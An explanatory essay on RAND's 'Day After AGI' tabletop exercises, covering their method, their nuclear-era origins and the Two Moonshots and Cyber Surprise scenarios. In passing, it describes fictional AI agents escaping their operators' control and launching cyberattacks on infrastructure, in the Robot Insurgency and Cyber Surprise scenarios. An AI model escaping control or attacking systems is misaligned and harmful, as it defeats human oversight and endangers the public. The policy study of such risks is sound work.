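# RAND's Tabletop Exercises on the Arrival of Artificial General Intelligence

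## What RAND's AGI exercises are and how one is run

The RAND Corporation is an American nonprofit that studies public policy and has advised the US military for decades. Since the mid-2020s it has run tabletop exercises about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability across a wide range of cognitive tasks. A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion in which people play assigned roles and decide how to respond to a fictional crisis. In RAND's exercises, 10 to 16 people spend two hours on an emergency caused by very advanced AI. The participants are a mix of officials, former officials, analysts and outside experts. They typically play the president's senior national security advisers and must decide what to recommend.

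RAND calls these sessions Day After AGI exercises and runs them on its Infinite Potential platform. A run is one group playing a scenario once, in two stages called turns. After several runs of the same scenario, RAND publishes an after-action report summarising what the players said and recommended.

The exercises are part of RAND's Geopolitics of AGI Initiative. According to Mitre and Predd's *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, the initiative began in December 2023 to study how the US government should respond if AGI emerges. It brought in technologists, strategists, diplomats, economists, philosophers and regional specialists. Mitre and Predd do not commit to a date for AGI, but they consider AI that can substitute for or exceed human abilities technically credible. They argue that a government that assumes otherwise could have no ideas for how to respond when AGI arrives. In February 2025 they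 named five national security problems that AGI would pose. The initiative is now a standing centre within RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page lists gaming as one of its main methods, alongside research and expert meetings.

### A term without an agreed meaning

There is no agreed definition of AGI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) mentions two approaches. Some people define AGI as a technology that could perform every intellectual task a human can, at least as well as a human. Others emphasize how quickly such an AI could reach superhuman ability. Mitre and Predd define it more loosely, as human-level or superhuman cognition across a wide variety of tasks, and add that the threshold may be unknowable. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues,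 2025), another RAND publication, defines AGI as systems that match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work.

A system can meet one of these definitions without meeting another. One that did most office work well but failed at some ordinary reasoning task would be AGI under Negele and colleagues' definition but would fall short of the "every intellectual task" standard, perhaps for years.

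Players also disagree about what AGI is. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, found that players' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had to act, which in turn depended on what they took AGI to be. Two advisers can therefore accept every fact in the same briefing and still recommend different things because they mean different things by "AGI".

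RAND sets its Day After AGI exercises at several levels of AI progress, and in some of them the problems come from systems that are very capable but fall short of AGI. Smith and colleagues still described AGI as hypothetical in October 2025.

### Why RAND plans for crises

RAND's AGI project starts with crises rather than with forecasts or draft legislation, for a reason that Smith and colleagues take from Predd's 2025 paper, "Riding the Coming Wave". The paper argues that the effects of AGI could be very large, but nobody can say what specific form they will take. The US government is therefore unlikely to deal with AGI mainly by making policy in advance. More probably, its policy will develop in response to particular crises and incidents. The government can still do contingency planning beforehand, so that it has more options when one of those crises comes.

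This is a claim about what is likely, so it doesn't rule out legislation before a crisis. It assumes that real crises will resemble the imagined ones closely enough for a plan to apply, and that they will leave time to use it. Plans prepared in advance would help little if AGI gave its first owner a decisive advantage within days, or caused a kind of trouble that no scenario had anticipated.

RAND's researchers' partial answer is to look for no-regret options, which are measures worth taking whoever or whatever caused the crisis. *Planning and Preparedness*, a page on the centre's planning work, widens the idea to investments that would benefit a society even if a given risk never materialised. It also reports a recurring finding that governments must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it begins. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) extends the case to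 people who doubt that AI will progress very far. It argues that leaders, whatever they expect of the technology, need to be ready to change their plans in response to events that could come this decade.

To explain why they use games, Smith and colleagues draw on a 1996 essay by Edward Parson on what people can learn from a game. They argue that gaming is useful when researchers do not know how the parts of a policy problem relate to one another, or do not fully understand which factors matter. Players' decisions and arguments then help to show how the problem is structured. Rich Girven, a member of the RAND team, says the aim is preparedness rather than prediction.

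The team wants answers to three questions:

1. Which key issues were players trying to make sense of, and what information did they want in order to judge them?
2. Which capabilities did players wish they had, or wish to develop?
3. Which playbooks does somebody need to write and validate?

In RAND's reports, a key issue is a judgment that the players' recommendations depended on. A capability is a tool or capacity that players wanted to have before the crisis, and a playbook is a plan prepared in advance for a given kind of crisis. All three are meant to identify work that someone could do now. For example, analysts can start looking for information that players lacked and needed to make a decision, and an agency can consider building a tool that players wanted but that does not exist.

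### The Day After format

The method is more than thirty years old. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes four series of exercises that RAND ran for the US Air Force on the spread of nuclear weapons after the Cold War. One scenario dealt with the loss of central control over the Soviet arsenal. In another, the United States faced a nuclear-armed opponent in the Middle East. A third began with a nuclear attack on an American ally in Korea, and the fourth was a nuclear conflict in South Asia between two states that were not closely allied with the United States. In total, 239 people took part in at least one exercise.

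Groups of six to 12 played advisers to the president, in a meeting of the sort that officials might hold just before the National Security Council sits down with him. Each exercise had three steps, and each step ended with a decision memo addressed to the president:

- **The Day Of.** The nuclear status quo changes in some critical way, and the group advises on the decisions that follow.
- **The Day After.** Somebody has used nuclear weapons, and the group advises again.
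- **The Day Before.** The group goes back months or years and asks which policies, adopted today, would make the scenario less likely or limit the damage.

The 1993 team had considered several other methods. A literature review would have covered only the small part of the policy community that publishes. Interviews would have taken too long. The team had no way to draw a random sample for a questionnaire. It also worried that percentages would look more precise than they were, and expected the answers to depend too much on the questions' wording.

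RAND also considered a two-sided game, with one group playing the United States and another playing the new nuclear power. This would have tested players' ideas against a live opponent. But each game might have developed differently, making it hard to compare groups' strategies, and running the games would have distracted the researchers from watching the players. RAND therefore gave up the live opponent to make strategies easier to compare, a tradeoff that carried over to the AGI exercises.

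In 1995 RAND applied the format to cyberspace at the Pentagon's request. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) reports six runs between January and June 1995, with changes to the exercise along the way. (Their short summary, *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace* (1996), reports three.) Senior national security figures and people from the telecommunications and information industries played through a crisis set around the year 2000, in which Iran threatened Saudi Arabia while critical information systems failed in the United States and elsewhere. Players had to cope with the possibility that the country would not know whether it was under attack, or by whom, a difficulty that players facing fictional AI agents also met thirty years later.

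Molander and colleagues thought the method suited a subject that was new, technical and unfamiliar to most people in policymaking jobs, because it also taught players about the subject quickly. They noticed that players almost always came to see the problem as more serious during an exercise, and said the same had happened to them. The 1995 results do not show whether the players were learning how bad things were or whether two or three hours in a vivid crisis would have alarmed them anyway. The same question applies to exercises about AGI.

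RAND's AGI team has kept the advisory meeting, the fictional president and the practice of playing one scenario with many groups. In the runs that Smith and colleagues describe, every player is also on the American side, so nobody plays China, an AI company or the AI itself. But notetakers now record the discussion, whereas the 1993 groups had to write a memo at every step. The Day Before was a full step and is now a discussion that only some groups hold. This is a loss, because players used that step to say outright what the government should do now. The AGI team partly makes up for the loss by working backwards from what players found they lacked.

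The AGI exercises also have no government client, unlike the nuclear study, which the Air Force sponsored, and the cyber one, which the Pentagon requested. RAND started them on its own initiative and pays for them from operating income and gifts. Smith and colleagues list Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy, Longview, Founders Pledge and Jaan Tallinn among the donors. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings or recommendations.

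### One run from start to finish

RAND designed the exercise to last two hours and require no preparation from players, so that the team could repeat it with many different groups. The team wanted a variety of groups because it does not know which kinds of expertise an AGI crisis would call for. It chooses players for their careers, institutional experience and knowledge, and schedules a session only when it is confident of getting at least ten people from varied professional backgrounds.

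Players usually represent members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level body of the National Security Council. A player representing the secretary of state, for example, speaks for the interests and responsibilities of that office but does not have to imitate any current or former secretary. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who has called the meeting. RAND gives some groups no government roles and asks them to draw on their own skills and experience instead.

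The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future. RAND chose a short interval because AI is improving quickly and it wanted to explore what a near-term crisis might look like. The interval can be even shorter. The Robot Insurgency runs began in spring 2025, and their crisis falls in late 2025 or early 2026, a year away at most. Players must assume that technology, geopolitics and American politics are much as they are today, and that current weak points remain, unless the scenario specifies a change. This rule stops players from inventing a new agency or defensive tool, so they have to respond to the crisis with roughly the government they already have.

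**Turn 1** opens with intelligence reports and publicly available information about an unfolding crisis. An expert briefs the group and takes clarifying questions. The facilitator then leads a discussion of what the United States should try to achieve, what it could do, and what might follow from each choice. The players' fictional staffs have prepared courses of action for them to debate. By the end of the turn, the players should have worked out what the crisis means for national security and recommended a course of action to the president.

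In **Turn 2**, the crisis usually gets worse, though it sometimes just goes in an unexpected direction. In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a week has passed and players learn who was behind a cyberattack they had been unable to explain. The expert briefs the players and takes their questions again, and they work out new advice based on the new facts.

RAND develops the scenario beforehand, including the second turn, so the situation apparently deteriorates in the same way whatever advice players give in turn 1. Players may find that frustrating, but it allows RAND to compare different groups' reactions.

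At the end of turn 2, the facilitator asks the players whether they would still make their original recommendations, knowing what they know now.

Some runs then include a backcasting exercise, in which the players consider what somebody could have done before the crisis to prevent it, or to reduce its effects if it was bound to happen. Players in the Day After exercises therefore reason backwards from a disaster. RAND (2025) uses the term differently in the proceedings of a June 2024 AI workshop it organised with the Long Run Institute, describing backcasting as an openly normative method for exploring hopeful outcomes.

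### How talk becomes findings

During the session, a dedicated notetaker listens for key issues, capabilities and playbooks. Players often name these themselves, but probably just as often they do not, so the notetaker also records those the discussion implies. If players keep returning to a question they cannot answer, the notetaker records it as a key issue even if nobody has called it one.

In the Robot Insurgency runs, for example, players could not agree on a response to the cyberattack until they knew who had launched it, so attribution, or establishing who or what carried out an attack, became a key issue. This issue led to a capability, the rapid analysis of AI systems and of cyberattacks that involve them. Players also wanted a plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, whoever turned out to be responsible for the attack.

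After several runs of a scenario, RAND analysts who observed the sessions compare the notes. They identify the issues on which the players' discussions and decisions depended, and the capabilities and playbooks that the US government might want to develop. The government could then ask analysts or intelligence collectors to try to resolve each key issue in advance.

RAND's own judgment therefore shapes the findings, since notetakers decide what a conversation implied and analysts decide which issues mattered most. The result is closer to a synthesis than to a transcript or vote count. The same was true of the 1993 study. Millot and colleagues explicitly claimed no statistical relevance for their findings, only that they had uncovered the main schools of thought in Washington. Runs of a scenario also differ slightly. Smith and colleagues made small changes to the scenario and the courses of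 action between runs to sharpen the discussion.

A proposal in an after-action report is something that players suggested or seemed to need, not a policy recommendation by RAND or a finding that it would work. Smith and colleagues plan to look for trends once a scenario has been run enough times, and only then to judge which policies would be best for the US government and others to pursue.

### How many exercises, and what RAND has published

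According to Girven, the team had completed 52 runs in the year to mid-October 2025, using nine scenarios and totaling more than 1,400 player hours. That averages about 27 player hours per run, or 13 to 14 people for two hours each, which is within the format's range of ten to 16 players.

The series has since grown. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page now reports "hundreds of immersive simulations" for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners, but does not break the number down by scenario or audience.

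RAND's published after-action reports include the following:

| Scenario | Crisis | Runs | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | China starts a crash programme to build AGI, then a US company claims to have it | 6 | 14 October 2025 |
| Robot Insurgency | A massive cyberattack turns out to be the work of uncontrolled AI agents | 4 | 22 October 2025 |
| Viral Uplift | An AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic | 10 | 6 April 2026 |

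The report on the last of these, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (2026), by Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, covers 119 participants, or about 12 per run.

The two reports from October 2025 cover ten of the 52 runs that the team had completed by then. Viral Uplift brings the total to 20, and RAND now puts the number of runs in the hundreds. Girven wrote that month that more reports would follow, including one on a scenario called Cyber Surprise, and that the team would eventually combine the results of different scenarios into practical recommendations.

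## Two Moonshots: China announces an AGI programme and a US company claims AGI

A moonshot is a huge, expensive project with one ambitious goal, like the programme that put Americans on the moon. In the first turn of Two Moonshots, China announces an AGI programme, and players have to advise the president before anyone knows whether it will work. A US company then claims in the second turn to have achieved AGI, and players have to give advice again before anyone knows whether the claim is true.

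### Turn 1: the Chinese programme

The US intelligence community reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme intended to achieve AGI within 12 months. This is the version that Predd and colleagues describe. In Girven's shorter account, China announces the programme. A decision that intelligence officers uncover is better evidence of a government's intentions than an announcement, provided their sources are right, because a government might announce a target to impress its rivals.

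If RAND set this scenario 12 to 18 months in the future, as it usually did, China's deadline fell two to two and a half years after the exercise took place.

The scenario's Chinese programme exaggerates real ones. *AGI Memo* (2025), from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American group concerned with technological competition, names two Chinese national programmes that openly aim at AGI. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence concentrates on fundamental research and training talent. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence works on safe and controllable AGI, emphasising cognitive science and neuroscience. SCSP found no American national programme with AGI as its named goal. It suggested that the most ambitious US effort might be a $2 billion one announced more than six years earlier, which is a hundredth of the cost of RAND's fictional Chinese programme.

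Players had to decide whether to believe the 12-month timeline. Even if intelligence officers were right that the Party had made its decision, the Party could be wrong that AGI was a year away. Spying can establish whether the Party has made its decision, but judging the timeline requires a view on how far current methods can go. In its early months, a programme that will fail would probably look much like one that will succeed, since both would be buying chips, securing electricity and hiring researchers.

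American analysts could also misjudge a Chinese AGI programme if they went by the size of its data centres. According to the journal American Affairs, Americans generally expect AGI to emerge from scaling up large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, while Chinese opinion is more divided. Some Chinese start-ups share the American view, but a Chinese programme could take a different route.

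### Turn 2: the American company

A leading US AI company has crossed a performance threshold that it claims represents AGI, and it asks for direct government support.

The government could check the performance by repeating the company's tests. Deciding whether that performance amounts to AGI is harder, because players did not agree on what AGI was. The company also stands to gain if officials believe its claim, which is a good reason for someone else to check it.

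The news could make players more or less worried about China. If the company is right, the United States has reached AGI first and may have time to be careful. But China would also have learned that AGI is possible and have a working system to copy or steal. A player who had called the Chinese timeline absurd in turn 1 would have to reconsider, since an American company would have done what China was promising to do.

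### Checking a claim to AGI

Doubts about the technical claims came up in both turns, and Girven lists credible technical verification among the themes common to the six runs.

A smaller version of the company's claim has already come up in real life. According to The Washington Times (2025), Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, said the company had told senior US officials, including members of the National Security Council, that it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. The Chinese company DeepSeek then became the first laboratory outside the United States to replicate OpenAI's breakthrough in AI reasoning, which cast doubt on that estimate. OpenAI may have sincerely believed its estimate, but while it could test its own models, it could only guess at what its rivals had not yet released. Officials checking a claimed lead therefore need information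 about the company's rivals too, even if the company gives them everything it has.

Checking on China is harder still, because Beijing has no reason to let American officials test its best system. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes from DeepSeek's sudden emergence that the United States and its allies have no reliable way to track China's progress in AI. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* estimates that the best American models lead China's by roughly two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14. If the lead were a year, the government could spend several months testing the company's system before deciding what to do, but tests might take longer than a two-month lead would last.

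If players accepted a false claim of AGI, the government might spend a great deal of money, hand over sensitive data and alarm China unnecessarily, whereas rejecting a true claim would lose it time. Someone who thinks that whoever reaches AGI first will stay ahead permanently would consider losing time much worse, and so has reason to act on weaker evidence than a colleague would accept. The players most worried about losing the race may therefore be the easiest for a company to persuade.

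### What holds the companies back

Players in the six runs debated which bottlenecks were slowing American AI companies. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulations. They also saw opportunities to give the companies access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data.

Each proposal assumes a different shortage. Public money speeds up a company only if the company cannot raise enough privately, and Asia Society describes private spending commitments already worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The case for government help with energy is stronger, because a company can't waive a regulation however much money it has. But a power station takes time to build even once it is permitted, so changing the rules might do little within the 12 months China has set itself.

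The government has data that companies cannot easily buy. This data might help them build systems for intelligence or military work, but it would bring AGI closer only if a lack of data is holding them back. Sharing it would also create a new risk, because anyone who stole a model trained on classified material might be able to extract some of that material.

Anthropic, an American AI developer, argues in *2028* (2026) that the most important ingredient is access to the chips used to train AI models. American companies develop the most capable chips, and the US government restricts their sale to China. Players can therefore try to slow China down as well as speed American companies up. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these restrictions, as would the fictional company in turn 2, because they hold back its Chinese competitors.

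Players wanted a framework for dealings between the government and the companies, so that they could work together more closely as the technology became more powerful. In Turn 2, the company wants support and the government wants to know whether the company's claim to have AGI is true, so officials could offer support in return for access to the system. Without a framework already in place, they would have to negotiate the terms during the crisis, with a company that knows more about the technology than they do.

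### What the United States would lose by coming second

Players disagreed about exactly how China reaching AGI before an American company would hurt US national security. They wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI gives its first owner a lasting advantage and what long-term benefits its use might bring.

How much a lead is worth does not depend only on how long it lasts. The United States could tolerate China staying ahead for years in a technology that made China's economy somewhat more productive. A three-month lead could be far more dangerous if China used it to disable American defences. Anthropic fears that authoritarian governments with powerful AI could carry out repression on an unprecedented scale and shift the balance of power among nations. The repression would fall mainly on people living under those governments, while the shift in power would threaten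 the United States directly.

Probably no agency could produce the quick assessment players wanted. Testing a model can show what it does today, but not whether its owner will stay ahead, which depends on how fast rivals copy it, what they steal and how governments respond. Asia Society argues that competitors can and will replicate AGI, noting that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, but other analysts expect a lasting advantage. An official assessment would be a forecast, and players could disagree with it as they disagreed with one another.

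### From one briefing to opposite advice

Predd and colleagues found that players' recommendations depended on whether they worried more about falling behind China or about threats to humanity. Players more worried about falling behind wanted to counter China's progress or accelerate America's. Those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some advantage over China to reach an entente, an understanding between rivals that falls short of an alliance.

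Two imaginary advisers show how this could work. Both have read the same briefing and believe all of it.

**The racing adviser** expects AGI to quickly help build better versions of itself, so she thinks whoever has it first will keep pulling ahead. She therefore treats China's 12-month deadline as the deadline for an American response, and in turn 1 she recommends slowing the Chinese programme and helping American companies. In turn 2 she sees the US company's claim as a chance to win. She wants to give the company money, electricity and data straight away, because China could catch up during the months spent checking the claim.

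**The safety adviser** may define AGI the same way. He thinks that a system which rapidly improves itself could escape its builders' control, whether they are Chinese or American. A 12-month crash programme worries him because people in a hurry tend to neglect safety. In turn 1 he recommends approaching Beijing. In turn 2 he sees two programmes under pressure to hurry, and he wants to test the American system before anyone expands it. If the company is ahead, he would use its lead to bargain for limits on both sides.

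Both sides of this disagreement expect AGI soon and expect it to be powerful. Someone who thought of AGI as software that could do most office work might side with neither, because businesses would take years to adopt such software and the government could respond through its ordinary procedures.

The racing adviser's case depends on several beliefs and weakens considerably if any one of them is false. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how it became popular in US policy circles, after the release of ChatGPT, to believe that AGI was imminent, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. Together, these beliefs led to the conclusion that the United States had to do everything it could to stop China from getting there first. If AGI is decades away, China is about to waste $200 billion. If it arrives gradually, the country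 in second place has time to catch up. And if being first brings no lasting dominance, the United States could recover from losing the race.

The safety adviser's case also has a weak point, because an entente requires a way to tell whether China is keeping to it. If American intelligence can't judge how far the Chinese programme has got, it will struggle to tell whether the programme has slowed. His case therefore depends on verification at least as much as the racing adviser's does.

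The disagreement can also be described as a prisoner's dilemma. RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) says this thought experiment was developed at RAND in the 1950s. Two captured criminals must each choose between betraying the other and staying silent. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but if both betray, they end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* applies this to the United States and China. Whether a country accelerates depends on how it weighs the benefit it sees in being first against the risk.

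Some invented numbers make the point clearer. Suppose that a country which accelerates alone gains 10 points from being first, and the other country loses 10. If both accelerate, or neither does, nobody gains a lead. Suppose also that each country that accelerates makes a disaster more likely, which costs both countries 3 points. The results, with the American score first, are:

| | China holds back | China accelerates |
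|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 0, 0 | −13, 7 |
| **US accelerates** | 7, −13 | −6, −6 |

The United States does better by accelerating whether or not China does. It gets 7 instead of 0 if China does not accelerate, and −6 instead of −13 if China does. The same is true for China, so both accelerate and each ends up with −6, although each could have had 0 if neither had accelerated. The adviser who favours racing is right about what each country should do on its own, but even she should want an enforceable agreement not to race.

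If the added danger subtracts 12 points instead of 3, accelerating alone gives the United States −2, which is worse than the 0 it gets if both hold back. If China accelerates, the United States gets −24 by joining in and −22 by holding back. It should therefore hold back either way, as the safety adviser recommends, though it would still badly want China to do the same. In this example, holding back becomes the best choice when the added danger outweighs the value of being first. The two advisers can agree on this logic and still disagree about those two numbers, which nobody knows how to measure.

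### Why aggressive options bypass normal process

Players who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response. Predd and colleagues note that such a response would mean bypassing the US government's traditional processes.

Those processes are slow compared with a 12-month deadline. Congress has to approve new spending. Agencies usually have to publish a proposed change to a regulation and consider comments before adopting it. A company's staff need security clearances to work with classified data. Players advising the president cannot remove these steps, so they would have to recommend emergency powers or exceptions to the rules.

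The workshop report *USG Role in Advanced AI Development* identifies similar obstacles to a government-led AI project. Budget constraints make large appropriations difficult, and officials may favour private development because they lack expertise of their own. The workshop also concluded that the government would probably prefer less coercive options that let it draw on private-sector talent. Advanced AI might arrive without a dramatic event to get officials' attention, and because the technology is moving quickly, the government might act too late to launch a successful project. The company's announcement in turn 2 could have this problem, because even a remarkable test score is much easier to ignore than a nuclear explosion.

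The report also notes that the US government has often led the development of ambitious, high-risk technology. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a model for people who want it to do so again. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a similar effort to build AGI.

The slow steps in a response give other people time to object. A congressional committee might ask for proof of the company's claim, and an energy regulator might point out that new power lines could not be ready in time. If the president skips those steps to act faster, fewer people can challenge the technical judgment on which the whole response depends. Preparation would avoid some of this problem. RAND argues that some ideas that now seem infeasible or unnecessary will look urgent and self-evident in hindsight. Congress could, for example, decide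 before a crisis what evidence a company must provide to qualify for emergency support.

### How racing could make a crisis more dangerous

Some options that would help American AI development could also undermine strategic and crisis stability between the United States and China. Strategic stability means that neither country sees much to gain from striking first or from a rapid military build-up. Crisis stability means that neither feels it has to attack first during a confrontation. Players considered these options more or less seriously depending on what they thought a first-mover advantage would be like and lead to.

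But Beijing may share the beliefs that lead the adviser to favour racing. If Chinese leaders think AGI will give the United States permanent dominance, they have a reason to act while they still can. An American race to AGI would then be more likely to provoke an attack.

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a different wargame, in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China to hold back its AI development. According to the moderator, this raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the world's most advanced chips are made. The moderator's judgment doesn't show what China would really do, but it is a plausible example of how an attempt to slow China's AI programme could lead to a military crisis.

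A country might also attack the AI programme itself. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) discusses "mutually assured AI malfunction", a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang under which states would sabotage any rival's aggressive bid for AI dominance. The name alludes to mutually assured destruction, under which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because both would be destroyed. In Two Moonshots, either programme could look like such a bid, so American players might want to sabotage the Chinese project in turn 1, and China might want to sabotage the American company once Washington agreed to support it.

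Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the two countries' choices mathematically. In the model, cooperation produces the most growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. In an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. The result depends on the model's assumptions about what each country wants, but it suggests that the benefits of cooperating may not be enough to bring about an entente.

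RAND's *Reducing AI Risks* (2025) notes that the risk of conflict could increase if either country achieved AGI, but that AGI's emergence could also create incentives for cooperation. The safety adviser would be counting on those incentives. If every player is on the American side, as in the Robot Insurgency runs, Two Moonshots can't show whether he would be right. Players can recommend an approach to Beijing, but nobody plays China and can accept it, reject it or pretend to accept it while continuing in secret.

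### Strategies that avoid the choice

In some later work, RAND researchers look for advice that both sides could accept. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, argue that to realise the benefits of AI, humanity needs an environment in which people live alongside AI and keep meaningful control over their lives, and enough stability among competing powers to build that environment. These two conditions depend on each other, so the safety adviser has to consider the balance of power, and the racing adviser can't leave safety until after the race.

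In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than on winning the race or restricting its pace. It would do this by making the AI ecosystem more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled military capabilities. This is attractive to players in Two Moonshots because much of the work would be useful even if the Chinese timeline were unrealistic and the company's claim false. But defences take time to build, and the company in turn 2 wants an answer now. The president would still have to decide whether to support the company, and on what conditions.

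## Cyber Surprise: China deploys a superior cyber AI first

In Cyber Surprise, the Chinese AI system already works and is undoing years of American spying, whereas players of Two Moonshots advise the president about AI systems that may never work.

US intelligence learns that China has built LING MAO, an advanced cyber AI. The system automates software engineering by analysing code, writing new code and repairing vulnerabilities, the flaws that let intruders into computer systems. As LING MAO comes online, the United States begins to lose its long-standing access to Chinese networks, because that access depended on vulnerabilities that LING MAO can patch at unprecedented speed.

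This outline comes from *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter's summary of RAND's report on six runs of the exercise in 2025. The groups playing members of the Principals Committee included RAND analysts, outside experts and, in some cases, former senior national security officials.

So far China has attacked nobody and is only repairing its own software, but the United States had been relying on the flaws. An intelligence agency inside a foreign network can read what passes through it. It can also stay hidden there in case it needs to disrupt the network during a war, which specialists call pre-positioning. Real governments accuse each other of this. Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, said the United States was pre-positioning against China's critical infrastructure even before the development of AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming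 China's Nation-State Hacking Operations*, many experts believe that China does the same in the networks of rivals such as the United States, Japan and Taiwan.

### A week of attacks

Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications. Taiwan suffers crippling cyber disruption just before a major typhoon, which threatens its semiconductor production and communications. The evidence points to Beijing but does not prove it. The Chinese state may have ordered the attacks, an AI may have escaped its operators' control, or somebody else may be exploiting the confusion. Predd and colleagues later included Cyber Surprise in a study of AI loss of control, probably because the scenario may involve an escaped AI. The study draws on 26 games and five scenarios played between June 2025 and February 2026.

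China may have secured its own networks and then attacked, but the events of the two turns also fit other explanations. China's actions in the first turn would have looked the same if it had only wanted better software, and anyone hoping to start a fight between Washington and Beijing would have had few better times to act.

The lost access also makes the attacks harder to trace. Reading Chinese officials' messages might reveal whether Beijing ordered them, but in this scenario the United States is losing the ability to do so. Once the typhoon arrives, officials in Taipei might also struggle to tell sabotage from storm damage, because storms cut power and phone lines too.

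### Sabotage, theft or a last look

Many players argued for aggressive countermeasures, either sabotaging LING MAO or exploiting any remaining access before losing it. Others suggested an intelligence operation to acquire the model. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes the players' willingness to escalate as striking but gives no count, so "many" could mean a large minority or nearly all of them.

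The mildest use of the remaining access is spying. American agencies would copy as much as they could before they were shut out, including anything about LING MAO. Sabotage goes much further, because it would damage a system that protects Chinese networks and that Beijing presumably values highly. The saboteurs would also have to reach any backups, or China could use them to restore LING MAO.

Stealing the model would not stop the patching, since China would keep its own copy. But American engineers could study the stolen copy to learn what China can do, and use it to look for flaws in American software.

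A less direct way to copy some of a model's ability is distillation, in which developers train a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. In a real case reported by Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that three Chinese AI laboratories had sent millions of queries to its Claude model through around 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They could do this because Anthropic sells access to Claude over the internet. China would have little reason to sell access to LING MAO, so American agencies would probably have to break in before they could query it.

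### How repairing software can provoke an attack

Several players described the situation as "use it or lose it". The phrase is familiar from nuclear strategy, where a country that expects to lose its missiles to a first strike is tempted to launch them while it can. In Cyber Surprise, the United States is losing its access to China's computers because China is fixing them, not because anyone is about to destroy something the United States owns.

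Players reasoned that the United States would lose access to some Chinese networks by the following week. It might need that access in a future conflict, but if it waited until it was certain, the access might be gone, so any operation worth carrying out should happen soon. Players also feared that the balance of power would shift permanently. That fear can make a risk of Chinese retaliation seem acceptable when it would normally rule out an operation.

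This example uses invented numbers to show how LING MAO changes the president's choice. Suppose the United States has access to 100 Chinese systems when the attacks begin, and investigators need two weeks to establish who is responsible. Ordinary repairs and upgrades would close off 1 per cent of the remaining systems each week, while LING MAO closes off 20 per cent. If the United States strikes, it gains 1 point for each system it reaches if China is responsible, but loses 100 points if China is innocent.

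If *p* is the probability that China is responsible, striking today is worth 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*). The president could instead wait two weeks and strike only if the investigators blame China. With LING MAO running, 64 systems would be left by then, so waiting is worth 64*p*. Striking today is better if *p* is above 100/136, or about 74 per cent. With only ordinary repairs, 98 systems would be left and *p* would have to be above 98 per cent.

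| | Ordinary repairs | LING MAO |
|---|---|---|
| Systems closed off each week | 1% | 20% |
| Systems left after two weeks | 98 | 64 |
| Systems left after ten weeks | 90 | 11 |
| Confidence in China's guilt needed to strike today | 98% | 74% |

In this example, faster patching makes it reasonable for the president to strike on much weaker evidence. This can happen without China threatening anyone, and its leaders might not realise they had given the United States a deadline.

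LING MAO could also support attacks, even though it looks defensive. A country whose networks are hard to penetrate can attack others more safely because it has less to fear from a counterattack. And a system that finds flaws in Chinese software could find them in American software, especially where both countries use the same products. Players who saw the patching as preparation for an attack had no proof, but their suspicion was plausible.

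The pressure could build on the Chinese side too. *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) points out that states often can't tell whether an intruder in their networks is spying, pre-positioning, sending a warning or about to attack. If American agencies rushed to collect everything they could from the Chinese networks still open to them, China might notice the sudden activity and mistake it for the start of an attack.

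### The case for waiting

Players knew that China might retaliate, and some thought the danger of permanent inferiority justified the risk. But the deadline matters only if the strike is worth carrying out, and the invented example above leaves out retaliation by a guilty China. If that retaliation would outweigh anything the strike achieved, the United States would lose nothing by letting the opportunity pass.

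This danger may be easy to underestimate because, as Booth and Reddie note, cyber operations generally destroy less than nuclear attacks and most conventional ones, which can make both launching and absorbing them seem minor. Players who would hesitate to recommend bombing a Chinese data centre might recommend disabling it with malicious code. Beijing might not see much difference between the two, particularly if the data centre housed its best cyber defence.

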